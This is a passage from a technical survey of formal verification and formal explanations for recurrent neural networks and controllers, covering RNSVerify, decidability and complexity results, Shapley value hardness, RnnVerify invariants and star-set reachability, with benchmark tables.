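LSTMs also contain products between gates. Each unit has five sigmoid or tanh activations and three products per step, so a 64-unit LSTM reading 50 words has 16,000 activations and 9,600 products. RNSVerify's encoding can't represent any of them exactly. One could replace them with piecewise-linear approximations, but a proof would then apply only to the approximate network unless the constraints also accounted for the approximation error. Later LSTM verifiers instead use linear upper and lower bounds on each product.

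Finally, an unrolled network accepts sequences of only one length, but the length of the input isn't fixed in advance. A controller that runs indefinitely has no last step at which to stop copying the network. This is less of a problem for explaining a text, because its length is known and perturbation sets replace words without adding or removing any. But a robust explanation computed this way doesn't cover changes in length, such as adding an extra "not" to a review.

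All of this work is repeated for every query, 50 times in a greedy search over a 50-word text. Some queries are easier than others, because every hidden state before the first free word is constant and the solver has to consider only the steps from that word onwards. If the search starts at the beginning of the text and frees the first word, all 50 steps vary in every query, for a total of 160,000 ReLUs over the whole search. If it starts at the end, at most 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 steps can vary, for a total of 81,600 ReLUs. This could cut solving time by more than half, since solving time tends to grow faster than query size. However, the fastest order may not give the most useful explanation.

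### What is decidable, and at what length

Slow verification is still possible in principle, but some questions about recurrent networks have no general algorithm. For ReLU networks, whether an algorithm exists depends on whether the number of steps has a limit.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for properties over a bounded number of steps if the network, the environment and the set of starting states all have piecewise-linear descriptions. For $t$ steps, the constraints need at most $t + 1$ times as many variables as the system's description, and an MILP solver can solve them. Explanation queries meet these conditions when the network uses ReLU activations, the text has a known length and the perturbation sets are boxes, so a complete verifier will answer every such query given enough time.

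The situation is less clear for sigmoid and tanh, even at a fixed length. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) presents a proof that a logic for specifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is equivalent to the first-order theory of the real numbers with exponentiation. Nobody knows whether that theory is decidable, a question known as Tarski's exponential function problem. An explanation query for an LSTM can be written in the same theory, because it involves only sums, products and exponentials. The equivalence therefore provides no general algorithm for LSTM queries, but it doesn't show that they are undecidable either, since they are a restricted kind of formula and may be easier to decide than the theory as a whole.

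Without a limit on input length, some questions are undecidable even for ReLU networks. Bollig shows that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLU hidden units, a sigmoid output and a finite vocabulary, whether any string scores at least one half. The same holds for scores above one half and for scores of exactly one half. The proof shows that these networks can simulate probabilistic finite automata, which move at random between a finite number of states as they read a string. The network's hidden state stores the probability of being in each of the automaton's states. It was already known that no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether it accepts any string with at least a given probability.

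Because the vocabulary in this result is finite, the difficulty comes from the unlimited length rather than from continuous perturbations of the embeddings. Hosseini and colleagues likewise prove that verifying agents with memory is undecidable in general for properties without a time limit. Neither theorem rules out a proof for a particular network, and tools can look for one as long as they're allowed to answer "unknown".

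Fixing the input length makes the problem decidable again, but not necessarily fast to solve. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU recurrent network accepts at least one string of a given length over a finite vocabulary. They reduce from the closest string problem, the problem of finding a string that differs in at most $k$ positions from every string in a given list.

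This makes even the simplest candidate for a robust explanation, the empty set of words, hard to check in the worst case. Suppose a network rejects a text and each free word may become any other word in the vocabulary. The empty set is then a robust explanation exactly when the network accepts no string of that length.

### Shapley values of recurrent networks

Marzouk and colleagues were studying a different kind of explanation. A Shapley value, the basis of the popular SHAP explainer, assigns each feature a number for its contribution to the output. With $F$ as the set of all $n$ features, the value for feature $i$ is

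$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output, or expected output, when only the features in $S$ are known. There are several ways to fill in the others. Baseline SHAP takes them from a reference input, such as a text of neutral words. Interventional SHAP draws them at random from a distribution, regardless of the known features. Conditional SHAP draws them from the same distribution given the known features.

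Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional Shapley values are NP-hard to compute for binary classifiers that are ReLU recurrent networks, even when all the features are independent. An input's Shapley values add up to the network's output minus its average output, and under a uniform distribution that average is the share of strings the network accepts. A fast way to compute the values would therefore also be a fast way to check whether that share is zero, which is NP-hard. Baseline values involve no random draws, but deciding their sign is also intractable (the paper classes the problem as coNP-hard). The proof builds a recurrent network that adds up votes in a weighted election, where a voter's Shapley value is positive exactly when that voter can change the result.

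Recurrence alone doesn't cause the hardness. Weighted automata also read a string step by step, but they update their state by matrix multiplication without a ReLU. Their baseline and interventional Shapley values take polynomial time to compute, even when the words depend on one another through a hidden Markov model. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk and Bassan, 2025) extends these results to linear recurrent networks, showing that their Shapley values can be computed in polylogarithmic time with enough parallel processors.

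Robust explanations are not necessarily as easy to compute for these linear models as Shapley values are. A Shapley value is a weighted average over many inputs, which an algorithm can sum all at once using matrix products, whereas a robust explanation depends on the single worst input. Probabilistic automata are a special case of weighted automata, so their baseline and interventional Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for a string of given length. But it is undecidable whether any string, of any length, reaches a score of one half, and Bollig's proof starts from this problem.

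### From RNSVerify to agents with memory

Later work on RNSVerify's problem makes the program smaller while keeping the answers exact. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) replaces the repeated unrollings with a recursive encoding. The constraints for each hidden state refer to the previous state's variables, which are already in the program, so each time step adds only one copy of the network and the program no longer grows cubically. The gain would be smaller for a text classifier, since a single unrolling also has one copy per word.

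Hosseini and colleagues (2025) combined this encoding with a quick preliminary check that propagates bounds through the network and the environment, one time step at a time. If the bounds are tight enough to prove the property, no MILP is needed. If not, they can still simplify it. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so $b$ needs no $\delta$. The solver then has one fewer choice at each step, and the exact encoding proves that $z_t$ is always 0.

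They compared the three methods on a simulated moon lander whose controller had two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property was that the lander's tilt would be less than a given angle after $t$ steps. These are the times for an angle of $\pi/30$, with a limit of 10,000 seconds:

| Steps | RNSVerify | Recursive encoding | Recursive encoding with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
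| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 8 | timeout | 336 s | 193 s |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392 s | 396 s |

In Hosseini and colleagues' results, the new method is between 1.3 and 4 times faster than the recursive encoding from four steps onwards, and 3.5 to 4 times faster at ten steps. These figures don't support their claim of an improvement of about an order of magnitude at larger numbers of steps. The largest gains over the recursive encoding come in the first three steps, where bounds alone are sometimes enough to give the answer. At five steps, the new method is about 150 to 170 times faster than RNSVerify.

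Ten steps cover only a short text. If a query about a ten-word text took as long as the last one in the table, a greedy search would take 66 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the lander's program also includes an environment and repeated decisions. But query time rises quickly with length. In another test, with two or four agents moving towards landmarks, the time grew almost exponentially over nine steps.

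The method also handles some properties with no time limit. To refute the claim that a system eventually reaches a goal, it looks for a "lasso", a path that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. The system could then repeat the loop forever. Both the environment and the network's hidden state must match their earlier values, since the controller might otherwise act differently the second time. The search requires the exact encoding, because loose bounds can make two sets of states appear to overlap when they don't.

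To prove that a system always stays safe, the method looks for an invariant, here a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. It can collect the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on until no new ones appear, or it can start with every conceivable state and apply the system's update until all the remaining states are safe. Hosseini and colleagues used both approaches on a cart that balances a pole. For a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units, they proved in 5 to 12 seconds that the pole would stay within each of four angle limits indefinitely. As with the pendulum, these proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics.

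A controller with a single layer of 32 units was harder to verify. The method proved the tightest limit, $\pi/40$, in 41 seconds, but ran out of time on $\pi/30$ and $\pi/10$. The invariant found for $\pi/40$ would have proved both, since a pole that stays within the tighter limit also stays within the wider ones.

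## Formal explanations for a controller acting over many steps

Bassan and colleagues also work with controllers, but they ask why a controller acted as it did rather than whether it is safe. They compute robust explanations for whole sequences of actions. As far as they knew, no one had done this formally before. Their networks are feed-forward, so each action depends only on the current state of the environment. This lets them check many candidate explanations without unrolling the network. They suggest that the approach extends to recurrent networks, where unrolling takes the most computation.

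### Explaining a sequence of actions

At step $i$, the network $N$ reads a state $s_i$, which is a list of features such as sensor readings, and chooses the action $a_i = N(s_i)$. A transition relation $T$ describes the environment: $T(s, a, s')$ holds if action $a$ can lead from state $s$ to state $s'$. A k-step explanation $E = (E_1, \dots, E_k)$ contains one set of features for each state. If these features keep their original values and every step obeys $T$, the network must choose the original $k$ actions. Formally, $E$ is a k-step explanation if

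$$N(x_1) = a_1, \;\dots,\; N(x_k) = a_k$$

for every sequence of states $x_1, \dots, x_k$ that meets two conditions: each $x_i$ agrees with $s_i$ on the features in $E_i$, and $T$ allows the step from each state to the next under the action that $N$ chooses. There are no perturbation sets, so a free feature may take any value in its domain that $T$ allows.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with their network of three binary inputs, which chooses action $c_1$ whenever the third input is 1 or the first two are both 1. The network chooses $c_1$ in the state (1, 1, 1) and again in the next state, (1, 0, 1). The transition relation $T$ requires only that the third input stay the same. Fixing the third input in the first state therefore fixes it in the second, and the explanation is $(\{3\}, \emptyset)$. Without $T$, the second state would need a fixed feature of its own. The guarantee depends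 on $T$ as well as on the network, and it doesn't cover any real transition that $T$ leaves out.

In the same year, *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, by Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, defined explanations that refer only to the initial state. In their planning model, the initial state and the actions determine every later state, so the explanations don't need to fix anything later. In one of their examples, a driver must cross a toll road, and the policy sends her to a cash machine first. The explanation should mention that she has neither a pass nor cash. If it also mentioned that the weather was sunny, it would expose a questionable reason for the decision.

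### Four search methods

The direct method is to unroll the network into $k$ copies, link their inputs with the constraints in $T$, and treat the result as a single network. Any algorithm for explaining a single prediction then works, but every query contains all $k$ copies.

Another option is to explain each step independently and combine the results. This is fast because each query contains a single copy of the network, and sound because each step's feature set guarantees that step's action whatever happened before. But it does not use the transition relation, so the combined explanation can contain unnecessary features. In the two-step example it returns $(\{3\}, \{3\})$.

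Incremental enumeration takes account of the transition relation but still puts only one copy of the network in each query. It starts with every feature of every state fixed, frees what it can in the first state, and then moves on to the second. While it works on state $i$, all later states are still fully fixed. By Lemma 1 of Bassan and colleagues, no action can then change unless $a_i$ does. The sets chosen for earlier states already guarantee the earlier actions. The later actions stay the same as long as $a_i$ does, because a memoryless network always chooses the same action in the same state.

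The query therefore has to check only $a_i$. For the second state, it checks whether $N(x_2) = a_2$ for all $x_1$ and $x_2$ such that $T(x_1, a_1, x_2)$ holds and both states keep the original values of their fixed features. The known action $a_1$ replaces $N(x_1)$, so the query contains only one copy of the network, as does the query at every later step. A search over 14 states with eight features each takes 112 queries, as it would with unrolling, but each query is much smaller. In the two-step example, the method frees the first two inputs of the first state and keeps the third fixed. It can then free the whole second state, which gives the explanation $(\{3\}, \emptyset)$.

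Selvey and colleagues prove a similar result for their setting. A set of facts about the initial state explains the whole sequence exactly when, at every step, the facts from that set that still hold, together with those that earlier actions brought about, explain the next action. In their experiments, unrolling was 5 to 10 times slower than the method based on this result. The proof assumes that actions have unconditional effects and that the policy chooses each action from the current state alone.

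Bassan and colleagues claim that incremental enumeration always returns a minimal explanation, but this doesn't follow if later states restrict earlier ones. Suppose that in the two-step example the third input could fall from 1 to 0 but never rise. The method would keep this input fixed in both states, since a 1 in the first state would no longer guarantee a 1 in the second. Fixing it in the second state alone would be enough, because an input that never rises must also have been 1 in the first. The explanation would still be robust, but longer than necessary. In one of the two test environments, the reading of the sensor facing the direction of movement similarly never falls, so some of the reported explanations may not be minimal.

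To find a minimum explanation, incremental enumeration has to try every possible explanation of each state in combination with those of the later states. Reverse enumeration avoids this by collecting contrastive examples, which are sets of features that can change an action when altered. A smallest hitting set of all the contrastive examples is a minimum explanation. Reverse enumeration first looks for contrastive examples within a single state, then works backwards to check whether the environment allows them.

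In the two-step example, changing the third input of the second state to 0 makes the network choose $c_2$. The transition relation does not allow this change while the first state stays fixed, so the method also tries changing the first state. With the third input at 0 in both states, the network chooses $c_1$ and then $c_2$. Every explanation must therefore fix the third input in at least one of the states. If no change to the first state had made the change to the second state possible, the method would have discarded the contrastive example as spurious. Going back one step can require trying every subset of a state's features, which is manageable with eight or nine features. In the worst case, however, the search is exponential in the number of steps.

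### Results for GridWorld and TurtleBot

Bassan and colleagues compared the methods on two navigation tasks, using Marabou as the verifier. In GridWorld, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a target. Its network has two layers of eight neurons and takes eight inputs: the agent's coordinates, the target's coordinates, and readings from four obstacle sensors. TurtleBot is a robot whose network has two layers of 32 neurons and takes readings from seven distance sensors, plus the angle and distance to the target. The tests used 100 executions of each task, lasting 6 to 14 steps in GridWorld and 6 to 8 in TurtleBot. Every shorter opening stretch of an execution also counted as an instance, which gave 931 instances for GridWorld and 647 for TurtleBot. The time limit was three hours per step.

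| Goal | Method | GridWorld: time | Size | Solved | TurtleBot: time | Size | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Unrolling | 304 s | 33 | 98% | 1,084 s | 6 | 91.2% |
| Minimal | Independent steps | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% | 1 s | 24 | 100% |
| Minimal | Incremental | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% | 764 s | 6 | 97.1% |
| Minimum | Unrolling | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% | 2,228 s | 6 | 27.1% |
| Minimum | Independent steps | 4 s | 35 | 98.3% | 77 s | 17 | 100% |
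| Minimum | Incremental | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% | 637 s | 6 | 28.8% |
| Minimum | Reverse | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% | 267 s | 5 | 96.8% |

Times and sizes are averages over the solved instances. When steps are explained independently, each step's explanation is minimal or minimum, but the combined explanation may not be.

For minimal explanations in GridWorld, incremental enumeration was about 300 times faster than unrolling, but in TurtleBot it cut the time by only about 30%. The constraints between steps, and the harder queries they create, probably account for most of this difference. TurtleBot's larger network can't be the whole reason, because treating the steps as independent also uses one copy of the network per query and took 1 second.

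Those constraints also explain why TurtleBot's explanations are so short. The sensors point 30 degrees apart, and every step except possibly the last is a 30-degree turn, so six of the seven readings after a turn are old readings shifted by one position. The angle and distance to the target also follow from the previous state. An eight-step execution has 72 input values, but at most 16 of them can vary independently.

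The sizes for unrolling in GridWorld are harder to explain. The largest "minimal" explanation had 112 features, which is every input of a 14-step execution. That can't be minimal, because the target never moves and fixing its coordinates at one step fixes them at every step. There is a similar discrepancy in the minimum explanations, where unrolling returned up to 32 features but reverse enumeration, which solved nearly all the instances, never needed more than 16. Inconclusive queries may have left some features fixed, so the comparison of sizes is less reliable than the comparison of solved instances.

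In GridWorld, one minimum explanation used five features to cover eight steps. It fixed part of the agent's location at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step. The agent would then follow the same path regardless of its other sensor readings.

Bassan and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP, letting each choose as many features as reverse enumeration had used. For single-step executions, LIME's choice was a valid explanation in 15% of GridWorld cases and 20% of TurtleBot cases, and SHAP's was valid in 2% and 23%. With two or more steps, neither explainer exceeded 2.1% at any length on either task. The test was strict, since the size limit meant that only a minimum explanation could pass. LIME and SHAP also aren't designed to find sufficient sets.

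### Why a hidden state breaks the shortcut

Bassan and colleagues write in their conclusion that the approach can be generalised to recurrent networks, including LSTMs, but they did not test this. The definition of a k-step explanation and the unrolling do generalise, but Lemma 1 appears to fail for any network with a hidden state. This apparent failure is an inference from their proof, not a result in the paper.

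The lemma requires each action to depend only on the current state, so that fixing the later states also fixes the later actions. A recurrent controller doesn't satisfy this condition, because its hidden state can carry the effect of an early observation into later actions even when every later observation stays the same.

The one-unit network and the text "warm witty brilliant" provide a counterexample to Lemma 1. Suppose the network gives a label after every word, and the label is positive when the hidden state is at least 3. The hidden states are 1, 2 and 5, so the labels are negative, negative and positive. Now suppose "warm" is free to range from 0 to 2 and the other two words are fixed. The label after "warm" is always negative, because the hidden state can't exceed 2. According to Lemma 1, no later label could change either. But if "warm" moves to 2, the hidden state after "witty"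 is 3, and the second label becomes positive.

The search can then return a false guarantee. Suppose it checks each word with one copy of the network, starting from the original hidden state:

- It frees "warm", since the first label can't change.
- It keeps "witty", which could otherwise raise the second hidden state from 2 to 3.
- It frees "brilliant", which can lower the final hidden state from 5 only to 3.

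The search returns "witty" as the explanation. But the allowed input (0, 1, 1) ends with a hidden state of 2, which makes the final label negative. Explaining each word separately, starting from the original hidden state, would lead to the same error.

One could try to make the lemma hold by treating the hidden state as part of the environment's state. The transition relation would then include the network's update, so a query about the last word of a 50-word text would need 49 earlier copies of the recurrent layer. Fixing a later state would also fix the hidden state it contains, which in the example would prevent "warm" from changing. The final explanation might include conditions on the network's memory, which a reader couldn't find in the text.

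A sentence classifier gives only one label, after the last word, so incremental enumeration has no intermediate actions to check. The classifier could compute a label after every word, but requiring all these labels to stay the same would be too strict. For example, freeing "warm" can change the label after "witty" but never changes the final label, because the final hidden state stays at 4 or above.

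What the search needs between steps is a bound on the hidden state. Let $H_i$ be a set that contains every hidden state the network can reach after word $i$ while the free words vary within their perturbation sets. A query about the next word can then use one copy of the network and let the previous hidden state range over $H_i$. For a classifier, the calculation continues to the last word and checks the label there. These are the sets for two candidate explanations in the example:

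| Fixed word | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $H_3$ | Final label guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| witty | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 8 | no |
| brilliant | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 | 3 to 7 | yes |

This procedure correctly rejects "witty" and accepts "brilliant". It is sound for any recurrent network as long as each $H_i$ contains every reachable hidden state. However, it loses part of the shortcut's advantage because freeing a word means recalculating the sets for every later word, whereas Lemma 1 lets the search stop at the current step.

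The sets in the example are exact. With several hidden units, a separate interval for each can be much too wide, as in the small network of Hosseini and colleagues whose output is always 0. Their preliminary check, which computes such intervals for the environment and the hidden state together, could supply the sets $H_i$, but the extra width might leave unnecessary words in the explanation. Jacoby and colleagues instead bound the memory with invariants, which hold at every step and don't have to be recalculated for each word.

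## Replacing the time steps by an invariant with RnnVerify

Jacoby and colleagues built RnnVerify around such invariants. It needs only one copy of the recurrent network, regardless of the sequence's length. It makes the time step an input and replaces the memory with a bound, which leaves a query about a feed-forward network that Marabou can solve.

### The snapshot network

Jacoby and colleagues call this feed-forward network a snapshot network because it represents the recurrent network at a single moment. They turn each memory unit into an ordinary input $m$, keep its connections, and add an input $t$ for the time step. The one-unit network then computes $\max(0, m + x)$, where $m$ is the previous hidden state.

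Without a further condition, $m$ could be any number. The invariant limits it to

$$m \le 3(t-1),$$

because at step $t$ the memory holds the state from step $t-1$, and each earlier step can have added at most 3. The original question was whether inputs between −3 and 3 can produce an output of 16 or more within five steps. In the snapshot version, the verifier looks for values of $x$, $t$ and $m$ such that

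$$-3 \le x \le 3, \quad 1 \le t \le 5, \quad m \le 3(t-1), \quad \max(0, m+x) \ge 16.$$

Since $m$ is at most 12 and $x$ at most 3, the output can't exceed 15, and the answer is "proved".

If the snapshot query has no solution and the invariant is true, the original query has no solution either. The converse doesn't hold, because a solution to the snapshot query may combine a time and a memory value that never occur together in the recurrent network. The time $t$ may even be a fraction, since verifiers treat inputs as real numbers. A solution also contains the input for only one step, so it can't be run through the recurrent network as a counterexample. RnnVerify therefore suits the greedy search better than the hitting-set search, which depends on counterexamples.

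### Proving the invariant and finding its slope

The verifier proves the invariant by induction. At step 1 the memory is 0, and $3(1-1) = 0$, so the bound holds. For the inductive step, the verifier assumes $m \le 3(t-1)$ and looks for an input between −3 and 3 that pushes the new state above $3t$. This is another query on the snapshot network, and it has no solution because the new state is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$. The bound therefore holds at every step.

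RnnVerify has to find the number 3 by itself. It considers only bounds of the form $m \le \alpha(t-1)$, with a matching lower bound, and for a single memory unit it finds the slope $\alpha$ by binary search. If the inductive step fails, the slope is too low. If the inductive step succeeds but the snapshot query still has a solution, the slope is too high to be useful. Starting with slopes between −8 and 8, the search for the toy network takes four attempts:

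| Slope | Inductive step | Highest output at step 5 | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fails | – | raise |
| 4 | holds | 19 | lower |
| 2 | fails | – | raise |
| 3 | holds | 15 | property proved |

Any slope of at least 3 and less than 3.25 would have worked. When no slope works, the search ends without an answer, either because the property is false or because its proof needs an invariant of a different shape. Jacoby and colleagues chose straight lines because most verifiers accept linear constraints.

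### Several memory units in one layer

Binary search no longer works when several memory units share a layer, because each unit's new state can depend on all the others. In Jacoby and colleagues' example, the first of two units computes $\max(0, m_1 + m_2 - x)$, with $x$ again between −3 and 3. Suppose the upper bounds have candidate slopes of 8 and 0. The first unit passes its inductive step, since its new state is at most $3 + 8(t-1)$, which is below $8t$. But the second unit can become positive, so its slope has to rise, and the higher slope loosens the bound on the first unit's new state.

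Jacoby and colleagues' example has three time steps, and over those steps the first unit's bound survives raising the second slope to 2, although they write that this invalidates it. At step 3 the first unit's new state is at most 3 + 16 + 4 = 23, and the bound is 24. A second slope of 3 does invalidate the bound, because the total is then 25. With that second slope, the inductive step for the first unit requires a first slope of at least $3t$ at every time step $t$, so the first slope must rise to 9 for three steps and to 60 for 20.

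RnnVerify therefore searches for all the slopes of a layer together, using a mixed-integer linear program that minimizes the gaps between upper and lower bounds. The program must include every time step, but only one layer at a time, so it is much smaller than an unrolled network. If the resulting invariant is too weak, RnnVerify adds constraints to force tighter slopes and solves the program again. Jacoby and colleagues also tried changing one slope at a time, which avoids the program but tends to need more attempts.

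For several recurrent layers, the tool proves the invariants in order and uses each layer's bounds for the next. A bound can be true and still fail the inductive step. An appendix example has two recurrent layers of one unit each and gives the second memory the bound $9(t-1)$ over five steps. If all the weights are 1, as the accompanying calculation implies, this bound is true, because the second state grows by at most 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 over the five steps, to a maximum of 45. But at step 4 the inductive query allows a memory of 27 and up to 12 from the first layer, which add up to 39, more than the bound of 36 for step 5. The slope would have to be at least 12 for the induction to succeed. The bound would then allow an output of 63, which is too high to prove the example's property that the output stays below 60.

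### Results on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks to recognise which of 20 people is speaking. Each network has about 220 neurons, but only two to eight of them have memory. The rest are 40 inputs, 20 outputs and five ordinary layers of 32 neurons each.

The evaluation used 25 random inputs of 40 numbers each, repeating each input unchanged at every time step for sequences of 2 to 20 steps. The property to verify was that changing each number by at most 0.01 at each step could not make the second-highest-scoring label score above the top one. The property did not cover the other 18 labels. Six networks, 25 inputs and 19 sequence lengths gave 2,850 queries.

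RnnVerify finished all of them, in a median of 5.39 seconds and a mean of 48.67 seconds. The slowest took 5,701 seconds, more than an hour and a half. Marabou's inductive-step queries accounted for 85% of the running time. The tool proved the property in 1,919 cases (67%) and was inconclusive in the other 931. These are the numbers of inputs, out of 25, for which it succeeded:

| Memory units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
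|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 + 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A plus sign separates two recurrent layers. The overall 67% depends heavily on the two smallest networks, where RnnVerify proved every query. With eight memory units in one layer, it proved robustness for only 2 of the 25 inputs at four or more time steps. A text classifier with 64 recurrent units in one layer would be far outside the range that Jacoby and colleagues tested.

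They attribute the decline at greater lengths to the linear template, whose bounds keep growing while the actual neuron values usually don't. For example, if the one-unit network has a recurrent weight of one half, so that $h_t = \max(0, \tfrac{1}{2}h_{t-1} + x_t)$, and inputs reach at most 3, the state always stays below 6. The smallest possible slope is still 3, since the first step can raise the state from 0 to 3, so at step 20 the invariant allows a memory of 57.

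The comparison with RNSVerify used a seventh, smaller network, because RNSVerify's implementation could not handle the other six. Both tools proved every query of up to 20 steps, but RNSVerify's running time rose much faster with the number of steps. On one 180-step query, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

These proofs are open to some doubt. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested the same small network with an exact method and found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 inputs at 20 steps. They counted a change to any label, not just to the runner-up, so both sets of results could be correct. But RnnVerify still proved the property for all 25 inputs when they raised the perturbation from 0.01 to 1, which is harder to explain and could point to a fault in the implementation. However,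 RNSVerify, which uses a different method, had also proved the property at 0.01, and Tran and colleagues did not identify a cause.

### Fixed words and free words

In its basic form, RnnVerify applies the same input condition at every step, but an explanation query needs a separate condition for each word. For example, if only "brilliant" is fixed in "warm witty brilliant", the first two inputs range from 0 to 2 and the third is exactly 3. The smallest single interval that covers all three is 0 to 3, and applying it at every step would allow a final state of 0. The true minimum is 3, which is just enough for a positive label.

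In an appendix, Jacoby and colleagues relax this restriction. The input condition may depend linearly on time, as in $4t \le x \le 5t$, and the output condition may refer to a single step. Piecewise-linear conditions are also possible at the cost of extra neurons. This is enough for the example. The condition

$$\max(0,\, 3(t-2)) \;\le\; x \;\le\; \max(2,\, t)$$

gives exactly the right range at each of the three steps. The memory is never negative, so the final state is at least 0 + 3 = 3, and "brilliant" is a robust explanation.

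The linear invariant can be too weak if the words come in a different order. In "brilliant warm witty", the fixed word comes first. The final state is still at least 3, but no lower bound with a positive slope passes the inductive step, because "warm" can be 0 and add nothing at step 2. The best remaining bound is that the memory is at least 0, which doesn't capture the contribution of "brilliant", so the query is inconclusive. A greedy search would return "warm" and "witty" regardless of the order in which it tried the words, and would never find the shorter explanation. Separate bounds for each word, like the sets $H_i$ computed earlier, would prove the shorter explanation immediately.

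The number of extra neurons may also become large. A piecewise-linear function through 50 arbitrary points can have 48 bends, each requiring about one ReLU. For embeddings of only five numbers, with an upper and a lower limit on each, this comes to 480 additional ReLUs. That is still fewer than the 3,200 in an unrolled network with 64 units, but the query again grows with the length of the text. Jacoby and colleagues didn't test any conditions that vary with time.

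### Polytope invariants for cognitive tasks

An invariant doesn't have to grow with time. In the network with a recurrent weight of one half, the fixed interval from 0 to 6 is an invariant, because a state of 6 and an input of 3 give a next state of 6/2 + 3 = 6. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) looks for such regions in several dimensions. Its regions are polytopes, shapes with flat faces, which can capture relationships between units that separate bounds on each unit would lose.

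The network in the study has seven hidden units and performs a task modelled on a neuroscience experiment, in which a subject watches dots that move at random but drift slightly to the left or right, then reports the direction of the drift. The task lasts 110 steps: 10 of waiting, 50 of noisy evidence and 50 in which the network must answer.

To build an invariant, Zhang and colleagues start with a polytope of possible states and compute its image, the set of states one step later. If the image lies inside the polytope, the polytope is an invariant. If not, they move the polytope's faces outwards until it contains the image, and try again. They stop if the polytope reaches states that could lead to a wrong answer. The process may never end. In the example with weight one half, starting from a state of 0, the upper limits 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on approach 6 without reaching it. A coarser way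 of enlarging the polytope would guarantee that the process ends, but often with a region too large to prove anything.

One property was that the network always chooses correctly when all the evidence lies within a given range on one side. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 ranges with a limit of 100 minutes each. Interval arithmetic settled 19. The invariant method settled those and eight more, which took 19 minutes on average. An exact method based on star sets finished none of those eight because the number of sets it had to track grew too large. On the last three ranges, the star-set method needed half a second, while the invariant method's polytopes grew to about 100,000 faces within 15 steps and it ran out of time.

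A second property is that a single strong piece of evidence can't decide the answer against all the rest. It is closer to an explanation query because it sets one time step apart from the others. This property was harder to check. The invariant method settled 23 of 48 cases, and the exact star method settled 29.

Each of these invariants applies only while the limits on the input stay the same. That suits an experiment with 50 steps of similar evidence, but in an explanation query the limits change from word to word. An invariant could cover consecutive free words only if one region enclosed all their perturbation sets, and the proof would then have to cover larger changes than the explanation requires.

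### Star sets

Tran and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every time step its own input set. They describe a set of hidden states as a star set,

$$\{\,c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k \;:\; C\alpha \le d\,\},$$

which consists of a centre $c$, directions $v_i$, and linear constraints on the coefficients $\alpha_i$. If $X_t$ contains the allowed inputs at step $t$, the next set of hidden states is

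$$H_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W_h H_{t-1} + b) \oplus W_x X_t\big),$$

where $\oplus$ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. A fixed word is a set with a single point and a free word is a box, so an explanation query fits this form without any changes.

In exact mode, the method splits the star set in two whenever the input to a ReLU can be either positive or negative. The resulting analysis is sound and complete. Because the description of each star set keeps the coefficients for earlier inputs, the tool can recover every input sequence that changes the label. A hitting-set search could use these counterexamples directly.

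The disadvantage is that the number of sets can double with every unit at every step. On the small network, 10 of the 25 inputs needed only one set at 20 steps. The hardest needed 3 sets at 5 steps, 34 at 10, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20, and took 378 seconds. At the same rate of growth, 50 steps would require nearly 8 billion sets. Tran and colleagues let the input vary at every step, so fixing some of the words would reduce the splitting. At 20 steps, the exact mode was on average about ten times faster than RNSVerify.

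The approximate mode avoids splitting by enclosing each uncertain ReLU in a triangle. If the number entering it lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the output $y$ satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge p, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(p-l)}{u-l},$$

where $p$ is the number that enters. Relationships between units survive this step. In the small network of Hosseini and colleagues whose output is always 0, intervals gave an upper bound of 3 after three steps. The triangles give 1.5, which is enough to prove the limit of 2. The user can also choose how many of the values $l$ and $u$ the tool computes precisely, with linear programs, and how many it estimates. Estimating all of them is the fastest option, called full relaxation.

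Tran and colleagues ran the approximate mode and RnnVerify on the six speaker-recognition networks. These are the results at 20 steps, as the number of inputs proved out of 25 and the average time:

| Memory units | RnnVerify | Star sets | Star sets, full relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 (5.0 s) | 23 (0.08 s) | 23 (0.05 s) |
| 2 + 2 | 25 (8.3 s) | 9 (92 s) | 6 (0.3 s) |
| 4 | 12 (151 s) | 25 (0.1 s) | 24 (0.05 s) |
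| 4 + 2 | 15 (14 s) | 18 (14 s) | 15 (0.3 s) |
| 4 + 4 | 8 (2.6 s) | 21 (509 s) | 12 (0.4 s) |
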